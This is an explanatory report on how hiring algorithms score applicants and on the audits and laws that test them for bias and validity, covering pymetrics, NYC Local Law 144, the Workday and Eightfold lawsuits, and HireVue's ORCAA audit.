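# How hiring algorithms are audited for fairness and validity, and what the audits miss

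## How hiring algorithms turn applicants into scores

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters people who apply for a job. The term in New York City law is "automated employment decision tool". Some apply a fixed rule, such as removing everyone who lacks a required licence. Others use machine learning to derive a scoring formula from data about earlier applicants or current employees, and the employer applies that formula to new applicants. Both kinds give the employer a ranked or shortened list, and applicants left off it may never learn why.

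Regulators, employers and vendors have turned to audits because a score can decide who gets work. An audit usually compares how often the software selects members of different groups, such as women and men. Sometimes the auditors also check whether the scores predict anything about later work. Critics object that auditors don't first ask whether the quality a score is supposed to measure, such as "personality", "job fit" or "ability", is real, matters to the job and is reflected in the score. Both the audits and the objection depend on how the software produces a score.

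### The stages of hiring

Researchers commonly divide hiring into four stages. In sourcing, the employer builds a pool of candidates through advertisements, job platforms and searches of professional networks. Screening cuts that pool down to a number that people can interview. Interviewing follows, and in selection the employer decides who gets an offer. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, use this scheme and warn that the boundaries are not rigid. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, fold interviews into selection and add a post-hiring stage called evaluation, because records of who stayed and who got good reviews become the data for the next screening model.

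Software most often rejects applicants at the screening stage. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to figures collected by Fabris and colleagues, and large employers can receive thousands.

Few companies rely on one program. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) points out that, for a single job, one tool may find a person on social media, another may parse their résumé, a third may test them and a fourth may compile a profile for the hiring manager. Each tool can choose only from the people the earlier ones let through. If an outreach tool reaches few women, the résumé ranker will have few women to rank, however carefully it has been checked.

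### Kinds of tool

Résumé screeners, the most familiar kind of hiring algorithm, often run inside an applicant tracking system, the database in which an employer keeps its applications. According to *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, the system usually removes applicants who lack a stated credential, then ranks the rest by criteria such as years of experience or keywords. In the report's survey, 48% of employers filtered candidates for lower- and middle-skill jobs by whether their résumés showed a gap of more than six months. Such a filter cannot distinguish a gap caused by a difficult pregnancy or a spouse's military posting from any other.

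Newer screeners use large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. The software gives the model a résumé and a job description, with a written prompt to rate the match or rank several candidates. The selection criteria come from that prompt and from whatever the model learned from its training text, rather than from an explicit list as in a keyword filter. Applicants use the same models to write their résumés, and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines whether a model favours its own writing.

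In a recorded video interview, the candidate answers preset questions without a live interviewer. Software extracts features from the recording, such as facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice, and uses them to infer personality or "hireability". More recently, vendors have offered interviews that an AI system conducts. *Better Together* (2025) examines what such interviews can add to a résumé.

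Questionnaires and games make up much of the rest. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments in April 2019 and found that 11 offered questions, six video analysis and six games, with several vendors offering more than one. That count predates the language-model screeners and is now mainly of historical interest. Some tools predict personality without a test. Humantic, for example, built a personality profile from a candidate's résumé, LinkedIn page and Twitter account.

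Sloane and colleagues sort screening tools by what they are supposed to measure: experience, skill, ability or personality. The sorting is useful because tools vary widely in how directly their evidence bears on that quality. A programming test has a programmer do a small piece of the job, while a personality profile drawn from tweets rests on assumptions about what tweets reveal, whether personality is stable and what the job needs.

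### How many employers use them

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring depend heavily on what one counts. The best recent American figure comes from SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, which surveyed its panel of personnel professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in their personnel work. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in their personnel work. The panel is unweighted, and the report gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so these figures are only a rough guide to American employers as a whole.

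Even the 27% is too broad here, because SHRM includes writing job postings and scheduling interviews along with screening and matching résumés. The figure may also miss some systems, since a respondent whose software merely deletes résumés with gaps might not call that AI. The trend is not entirely clear either. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites earlier SHRM surveys in which the share using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, which is higher than the 39% of that December. Differences in sample or wording probably explain the apparent fall.

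Some research papers cite a much larger number. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) opens by saying that over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The figure comes from Fuller and colleagues' survey of 2,275 executives at firms with 50 or more employees, conducted in January and February 2020. Two-thirds of the executives were in Britain and Germany. Only 63% said their firm used a recruitment management system (75% in the United States, 58% in Britain, 54% in Germany). The survey reported that 94% of employers used "their" system to filter or rank candidates for middle-skill jobs, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs. If those percentages cover only firms that had a system, as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* interprets them, then about 59% of all surveyed firms (0.63 × 0.94)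 filtered or ranked middle-skill candidates this way. Much of this was simple rule-based filtering of the kind described above.

Other surveys vary just as widely. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 12.1% of 1,725 respondents reported that applicant tracking systems handled all screening tasks, 29.5% reported frequent use and 20.3% reported no use. Companies that sell to this market report higher numbers. Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) says 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a survey by the résumé company Resume Genius, which found that nearly 80% of hiring managers used AI, but only 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. By comparison, about 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI of any sort in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus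 Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

### A worked example: pymetrics

The vendor pymetrics, which sold game-based screening to large employers, is a good example because outsiders have seen an unusual amount of its data. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company changed owners in August 2022, and this section describes the system in those records.

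An applicant played 12 or 16 short games on the pymetrics website. The company had designed the games to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. The software recorded many details of how the person played. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics kept the results for 330 days, so one sitting could decide several applications to different employers.

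To build a model for a particular job, the company then trained a classifier to distinguish current employees in that role from random profiles in its own database. It used the gameplay of at least 50 employees as positive examples and the random profiles as negative examples. Employers influenced the result mainly by choosing which employees served as positive examples.

The logic of such a classifier fits in one line. Let *E* be the share of the chosen employees who play in a certain way, and *R* the share of random profiles who play in that way. If the training gives both groups equal weight, an ideal classifier returns

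*p* = *E* / (*E* + *R*)

Suppose a pattern of play occurs in 6% of the employees and 4% of the random profiles. Then *p* = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6. If the percentages were reversed, *p* would be 0.4. A real model only approximates this calculation. With as few as 50 employees and many gameplay features, some of the differences it finds may be due to chance unless the developers guard against this.

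Every applicant received a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm output "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it, though some clients preferred finer divisions, such as red, yellow and green, or five tiers. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below 0.5, or about 1,000 of the 2,404 that the average position drew. The employer formally kept the decision, but Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because no recruiter could read that many applications by hand.

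Several inferences connect the games to a hiring decision, and each can fail separately:

- From gameplay to trait. Someone who takes chances in an online game is supposed to be a person who takes chances elsewhere, including at work.
- From trait to resemblance with current staff. The people who hold the job are supposed to differ from everyone else in these traits, and to differ because the work calls for it, not because of whom the company happened to hire in the past.
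- From resemblance to future performance. An applicant who plays as the staff play is supposed to work as well as they do, which also presumes that the chosen staff are good at their jobs.

Fabris and colleagues distinguish game-based models that explicitly estimate competencies from models that look for similarity to desirable candidates, such as current employees. The pymetrics classifier is the second kind. Its score depends only on that similarity, so trait labels in the company's materials, such as "altruism", don't affect it. The training data also didn't identify anyone as bad at the job. The negative examples were people who had once played the games, some of whom might have done the job very well. An employer could improve the model by nominating only its best performers as positive examples, but the model would still compare them with these other players rather than with weaker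 colleagues.

Bommasani and colleagues examined racial differences and repeated rejections in this data, but they did not test whether gameplay predicted performance.

### The vocabulary of measurement

In work psychology, a *construct* is a quality that a tester must infer because nobody can observe it directly, such as conscientiousness, leadership or the altruism in the pymetrics games. A *criterion* is the outcome that a score is meant to predict, such as a supervisor's rating, sales or how long a new employee stays.

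*Reliability* is the consistency of a score across occasions, formats or equivalent inputs. An applicant who plays the same games on Monday and again on Thursday should get roughly the same result. Reliability mattered a good deal at pymetrics, where the result of a single sitting could count for most of a year. But a consistent score may still not predict job performance. Height, for example, can be measured consistently but doesn't show how well someone will do bookkeeping.

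*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score. It therefore belongs to a particular use and not to the test as such; a typing test may be valid for hiring typists and worthless for hiring surgeons. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, recognize three kinds of evidence for it. Raghavan and colleagues illustrate each:

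| Kind of evidence | What the employer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion validity | Scores are related to a job outcome | Salespeople with higher scores sell more |
| Content validity | The test samples the actual work | A coding interview for a programmer |
| Construct validity | The score reflects a characteristic that good performance requires | A leadership test that does measure leadership, for a job that needs it |

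For pymetrics, criterion evidence would mean comparing hired applicants' scores with their later ratings. Construct evidence would include checking whether people who appear altruistic in the games also appear altruistic on other measures. Content evidence would be hard to get because few jobs resemble short online games.

Many psychologists dispute this conception of validity, as Raghavan and colleagues note, though there is broad agreement that a test needs some kind of validation. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. The vocabulary predates this dispute and will probably remain in use after it.

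### Equal selection and useful measurement

Suppose an employer replaced the games with a lottery that recommended 58% of all applicants. With enough applicants, every group would pass at nearly the same rate, and an auditor who compared selection rates would find no problem, even though the lottery measures nothing about the applicants. Sloane and colleagues discuss a more realistic case, software that claims to judge a candidate's trustworthiness from facial expressions in a video. They argue that the claim lacks scientific support and that checking for group differences cannot fix this.

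Raghavan and colleagues report that cognitive tests have some power to predict performance but often put minority candidates at a disadvantage, even though those candidates perform similarly on the job. Algorithmic scores can also be informative. *Better Together* cites a 2017 study by Hoffman and colleagues in which managers who overrode a job-test score hired people who left sooner than the algorithm's choices would have. That result is evidence that the score was useful for predicting length of stay, but it has no bearing on how the test treated different groups.

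So a tool's equal selection rates across groups and its relevance to the job need separate evidence. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes about civil rights law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She treats relevance as the basic test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" In disparate impact cases, though, an American employer has had to answer that question only after someone has shown a substantial gap in selection rates.

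## What the law asks an audit to test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under it, an American employer has to justify a test only after someone has shown a gap in results between groups. Cities, states and the European Union have since added rules for hiring software. Most of these rules require an employer or vendor to count, disclose or document something, but few require anyone to show that the software picks good workers.

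### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Title VII explicitly forbids an employer to reject someone because of race or sex. The employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both kept out black workers more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held that an employer could violate Title VII by using such requirements, even without intending to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

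A case that goes to trial now has three steps, which the Justice Department's legal advisers set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
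3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose a game-based test recommends 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The women's rate is three-fifths of the men's, and US agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. If a rejected woman proves that the test causes the gap, the employer has to defend it, perhaps with a study showing that higher scorers later sold more. She could reply that without two of the games, the test would predict sales just as well and recommend 45% of the women.

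Now suppose the test recommends 50% of each group. Her case fails at the first step, and the employer never has to produce the sales study, or even have done one. The Uniform Guidelines explicitly exempt employers from validity studies where a selection procedure has no adverse impact. Validity is therefore a defence. An employer has a legal reason to compare selection rates as soon as it starts using a tool, but to find out whether the tool works only if that comparison shows adverse impact.

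The comparison can also cover too much of the hiring process. Under the Guidelines, the duty to validate arises when the "total selection process" has an adverse impact, so a résumé ranker that favors one group can go unexamined if later interviews restore the balance. The Supreme Court closed part of this gap in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which lets a rejected applicant challenge a single step even when the final hires are balanced.

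When the Guidelines require validity evidence, they require extensive documentation. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items for a study of criterion validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. In a criterion study, for example, the employer must describe every job outcome it collected and how it measured each one, report the average and spread of the scores, and disclose any statistical correction for an unreliable test. The newer rules on hiring software don't come as close to specifying a validity audit.

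### The federal retreat

The federal agencies have stopped using the disparate impact doctrine. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate it from civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also no longer offers guidance on assessing adverse impact in hiring software.

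On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. It argues that nearly every hiring practice has an adverse impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will adjust their results by race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had scored higher. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the department had broken Title VII by doing so, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

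To remove this pressure, the Office reads all three steps in the employer's favour. The applicant must prove that the challenged practice caused the gap, rather than an outside factor or another part of the hiring process. The employer then need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. An alternative practice must serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, the employer's judgment stands.

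The change to the second step matters most for validity. A vendor could defend a reaction-time game with a plausible explanation of why quick reactions help in a warehouse, without data showing that faster players make better packers. "Irrational or arbitrary" practices would still fail, and these might include using software marketed as able to judge trustworthiness from a face.

The Office's position on the exemption from validity studies is reasonable, because an employer must still compare the groups to know that its tool has no adverse impact. The presumption that tests are job-related is harder to defend. Congress put the burden of demonstrating job-relatedness on the employer, and the Office justifies a lighter burden mainly by arguing that a stricter reading would make the statute unconstitutional. The National Women's Law Center (2026) objects that these "corrections" would make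 it easier to exclude capable workers and would disregard what Congress intended in 1991. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, called the opinion "legally flawed".

Courts don't have to follow the opinion. Lawyers and labour economists in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* say it can't protect employers from private suits or state enforcement. The Office also did not address age discrimination, because the Constitution gives age less protection than race. Some states have strengthened their own laws. In December 2025, New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights statute, and New Jersey adopted detailed rules on it.

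The Uniform Guidelines may not last much longer. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind them from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has since sent the rescission to the White House for review, but news outlets had not reported a final rule by early December. Other agencies that adopted the Guidelines could keep applying them. The record-keeping duty is on a separate, slower schedule. The White House renewed it unchanged in June 2026 for another three years, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

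Rescission would leave employers without an agency-approved method of proving that a test is job-related, though, as the National Law Review analysis points out, they could still lose a disparate-impact case. Judges may keep using the old validation principles because those principles draw on decades of research and on Supreme Court decisions.

Federal agencies hiring their own staff face a different rule. When OPM dropped the Guidelines from its regulations, it kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. That requirement applies whether or not there is a gap between groups, so an agency that hired by fair lottery would violate it because a lottery isn't job-related.

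### New York City's Local Law 144

Under Title VII, an applicant has to find the gap, usually after being rejected and without access to the data. New York City's Local Law 144 instead makes the employer pay to measure it in advance. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must obtain an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool (Thrift, 2026, *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*).

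*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the statute as covering "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must also produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that last condition narrowly. A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The law therefore does not cover a match score that a recruiter weighs equally with her own reading of the résumé, even if she uses the score to decide which résumés to open first.

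For a covered tool, the auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish these rates and the resulting impact ratios, along with the number of applicants, the number whose sex or race is unknown, the source of the data and the date of the audit.

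The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help an applicant with the first step of a Title VII case. The law doesn't require comparisons by age or disability, so a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50 could still show no disparities in its audit. Nor does it require the auditor to test validity, which would mean asking what the score is supposed to measure and whether people with higher scores do better work.

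Few employers publish audit reports or transparency notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 transparency notices (3.3%). Some of the missing reports may be violations. But each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons for deciding that the tool is exempt. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a company that ignores the law from one that uses no such software or has concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions. The researchers call this situation "null compliance."

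Interviews suggest that the law's definition of a covered tool is a large part of the problem. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They also criticized the law's reliance on publicity to change what employers do. Publicity can hardly work when so few reports exist, and an applicant who finds one learns nothing about how the tool treated her own application.

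The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, then examined the enforcement agency. The review, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. City officials had surveyed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. They called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among their reasons.

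The 17 are potential violations, and a sample of 32 is too small to show much about the city's employers overall. Still, the difference between 17 and one is too large to explain by borderline cases. It also fits the students' findings, because the Comptroller's statement on 100 Percent Bronx (2025) explains that officials had the most trouble spotting violations where an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. A complaint-based system won't find such employers, because their applicants don't know there is anything to complain about.

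The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so better enforcement could make non-compliance expensive. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither the city's agreement nor the study adds age, disability or validity to what an auditor must test.

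### Other states and the European Union

Illinois and Connecticut regulate the outcomes of hiring algorithms and leave testing to employers. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 took effect on October 1, 2026, and Mills reports that it bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

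California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They don't require bias testing, but a court may consider whether an employer tested and how well. The state's separate privacy rules come closer to addressing validity. From January 2027, they let people opt out of some automated decisions, with an exception for hiring tools that work for the business's purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the exception would need some evidence that its tool works, although the rules don't specify how much.

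Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, required more. Employers would have had to assess high-risk systems every year and record the metrics they used to evaluate performance and the risks of discrimination, including by age and disability. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026 so they could revise it first.

The EU AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The developer must examine its data for bias, document how the system works, provide for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. For hiring systems, the developer can carry out the required assessment without an outside auditor. These duties were set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

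In one respect, the Act's accuracy duty demands more than American law does on validity, because it applies whether or not groups differ. But accuracy is measured against the target the developer has chosen. A model trained to pick the résumés that recruiters liked in the past could match their choices 95% of the time without predicting how well anyone works.

| Rule | What someone must measure or record | Where validity comes in |
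|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Nothing in advance; the applicant must prove a gap | As the employer's defence |
| New York City | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, yearly | Nowhere |
| Illinois | No required test; notice of AI use | No separate requirement |
| Connecticut (rule on defences) | No required test | No separate requirement |
| California | Four years of records; bias testing is optional | In the hiring exception to the privacy opt-out |
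| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Yearly impact assessment | Partly, through performance metrics |
| EU AI Act | Bias in the data, accuracy, technical documentation | Partly, through accuracy |

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Plaintiffs can use a lawsuit to obtain records that none of these rules makes public. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that its recommendation system had a disparate impact by race, age and disability.

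Mobley argues that Workday acted as the "agent" of the employers that turned him down, because they had handed part of their screening over to its software, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The EEOC, which was then still willing to use disparate impact, supported him. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed. If the theory succeeds at trial, a vendor could be liable for the combined effect of its software at many employers, while Local Law 144 puts its duties on the employer that uses a tool.

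On May 16, the Northern District of California (2025) preliminarily certified a collective for the age claim, which let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join. The judge reasoned that he had substantially alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's system to score and sort applicants. She did not decide whether the system disadvantages older people, and Workday could ask her to reconsider once there was more evidence. In June 2026 she let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

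More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. Under an August 2025 procedure in the Northern District of California case file, an administrator checks whether each person applied to an employer that had used one of Workday's AI features since September 2020. The check can't establish that the feature scored that person's application.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the company's two filings, Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the collective's 15,000 members. It also opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants. The disputed features are Candidate Skills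 Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits; and Fetch, which brings up past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that these features can't be judged as one policy because each customer switches them on and configures them. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

In one of its weaker arguments, Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applicants to most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Finding out whether the software matters would require comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced with a feature on and with it off.

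The plaintiffs can't yet make that comparison for age. Workday says their expert didn't analyse age because the data the company handed over doesn't include it. The 15,000 could supply their own ages, but a comparison also needs the ages of the younger applicants who competed with them. The best-known lawsuit over hiring software therefore lacks an age comparison so far, as do the New York audits.

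The missing data may be recoverable. If so, the litigation could produce records that published audits lack, linking one applicant's scores to a particular employer's settings and to what the recruiter did next. It could also bring out validation studies, if Workday has any, but probably only after the plaintiffs have shown that the software causes a gap. On the age claim, showing a gap might not be enough to bring out those studies, because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

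### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another job seeker sued Eightfold, a vendor that rates how well applicants match a job, in a California court. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law about the files that companies compile on people for lenders, landlords and employers, and a similar California statute. They argue that Eightfold's profiles and match scores are consumer reports. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media.

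If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to tell applicants about such a report and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer would have to provide a copy, and the applicant could dispute mistakes in it. These requirements would apply even if there were no gap in results between groups, so the suit avoids the step that is proving difficult in *Mobley*.

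It could also reveal what information the vendor held on a particular person, where that information came from and what the software inferred from it. Selection rates can't provide this evidence. If an applicant discovered that her profile left out three years of management experience, she could have the profile corrected under the Act, which requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. But the Act wouldn't require Eightfold to show that people with more management experience do the job better.

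## Who sets the scope of an audit and what auditors may see

A company and its auditor can decide almost freely what an audit of hiring software covers, apart from the group comparisons that New York City prescribes. Jacob Appel of the auditing firm ORCAA said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* in early 2021 that an algorithm audit was whatever the auditor offered. Academics also use the word loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) note in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, though social scientists had reserved the term for field experiments on discrimination, such as sending employers matched résumés under different names.

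Someone therefore has to decide who audits the software, what they may see and which questions they will ask. If the vendor decides, it can get a truthful report that omits its most disputed product.

### Internal, cooperative and external audits

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its software. They can read the code, use real applicants' records and question the developers, but the company decides whether to share the results with anyone else. The Brookings paper *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, by the policy researcher Alex Engler, gives the example of Amazon, which discovered that its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. The public learned of this a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

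In a cooperative audit, the company gives outside auditors access under a contract. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), some of these auditors examine code and data, while others hold interviews and workshops with employees. For example, Northeastern University researchers tested source code and data in an audit that pymetrics funded.

External auditors work without the company's permission. They feed test inputs to a product, as in the audit of the personality tools Humantic AI and Crystal, or collect data from volunteers. They can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they rarely see data on the applicants an employer actually scored.

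| Kind of audit | Code and data | Access to staff | Independence | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Potentially everything | Full | Auditors work for the company | The company |
| Cooperative | What the company agrees to provide | By arrangement | Outsiders, usually paid by the company | The contract |
| External | Outputs, or volunteers' data | Usually none | No tie to the company | The auditors |
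| Regulator-led | What the regulator obtains | Interviews | A public body | The regulator |

Engler worries mainly that firms doing cooperative audits depend financially on clients who don't want unfavorable findings. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to agreed standards and can be liable for helping to conceal fraud. In 2021, Engler found no equivalent standards or liability for algorithm auditors. Ryan Carrier, who runs an organization that certifies AI auditors, calls cooperative audits "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*

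### HireVue and the dispute over faces

HireVue, a Utah company whose customers have included Delta, Hilton and Unilever, sells recorded video interviews and test games. Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI* quotes an October 2019 Washington Post article, which reported that HireVue's software analysed candidates' facial movements, word choice and voice to produce an "employability" score. According to VentureBeat, a HireVue executive said in 2019 that 10% to 30% of a competency score could be tied to the candidate's face.

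The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. *In re HireVue* accuses the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of using a secret algorithm to judge applicants by their appearance. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an expert on AI fairness, left HireVue's advisory board.

HireVue stopped building facial features into new models in early 2020 but didn't announce this until January 2021. Older models kept them until their annual review. Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, wrote in *Industry leadership* that visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other elements did, and that it added no significant predictive power to an analysis of the candidate's words. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that the benefit of visual analysis hadn't justified the concern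 it was causing, and also mentioned the negative press.

During 2020 HireVue commissioned two audits. It hired ORCAA to examine bias and Landers Workforce Science to examine validity.

### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA, the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, worked on the audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the product as a set of pre-built assessments for people early in their careers, including students. The software scored eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability, from recorded answers and games. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

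The auditors describe their method as "an extended conversation". They interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, asking each how the algorithm could fail and how that would affect them. They then made a grid of the stakeholders and their concerns, called the "Ethical Matrix", and discussed with HireVue which concerns would be dealbreakers. HireVue listed remedies for each priority.

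The conversations led to at least one discovery that an outsider would have struggled to make. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they seemed to contain too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA doesn't report whether the candidates did better or worse once the algorithm scored them.

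The audit also raised the question of who never finishes an assessment. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that some groups may be less comfortable than others with being interviewed by software, so HireVue's data could contain a selection bias. Comparing scores only among people who finished would miss this bias.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It stated that it had not examined custom assessments, which predict an outcome such as sales for a particular client. It considered validity only as far as fairness required, by checking whether the models reproduced the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. HireVue was still studying the effect of accents, and ORCAA relied on HireVue's statement that it had carried out the remedies.

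Vecchione and colleagues also criticize the report for omitting details of the dataset behind its finding on bias. Group differences depend on who is in the data, so a model that treats men and women alike in one applicant pool may not do so in another.

### How HireVue described the result

The HireVue press release of January 12, 2021 called the audited product "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business, and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. In the trade press, SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* also calls the use case representative, though it adds that the audit wasn't comprehensive. Zuloaga's post makes a smaller change to the scope. It quotes ORCAA as saying that "The HireVue assessments" work as advertised, but the published report says only "The assessments",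 after a page explaining which assessments the term covers.

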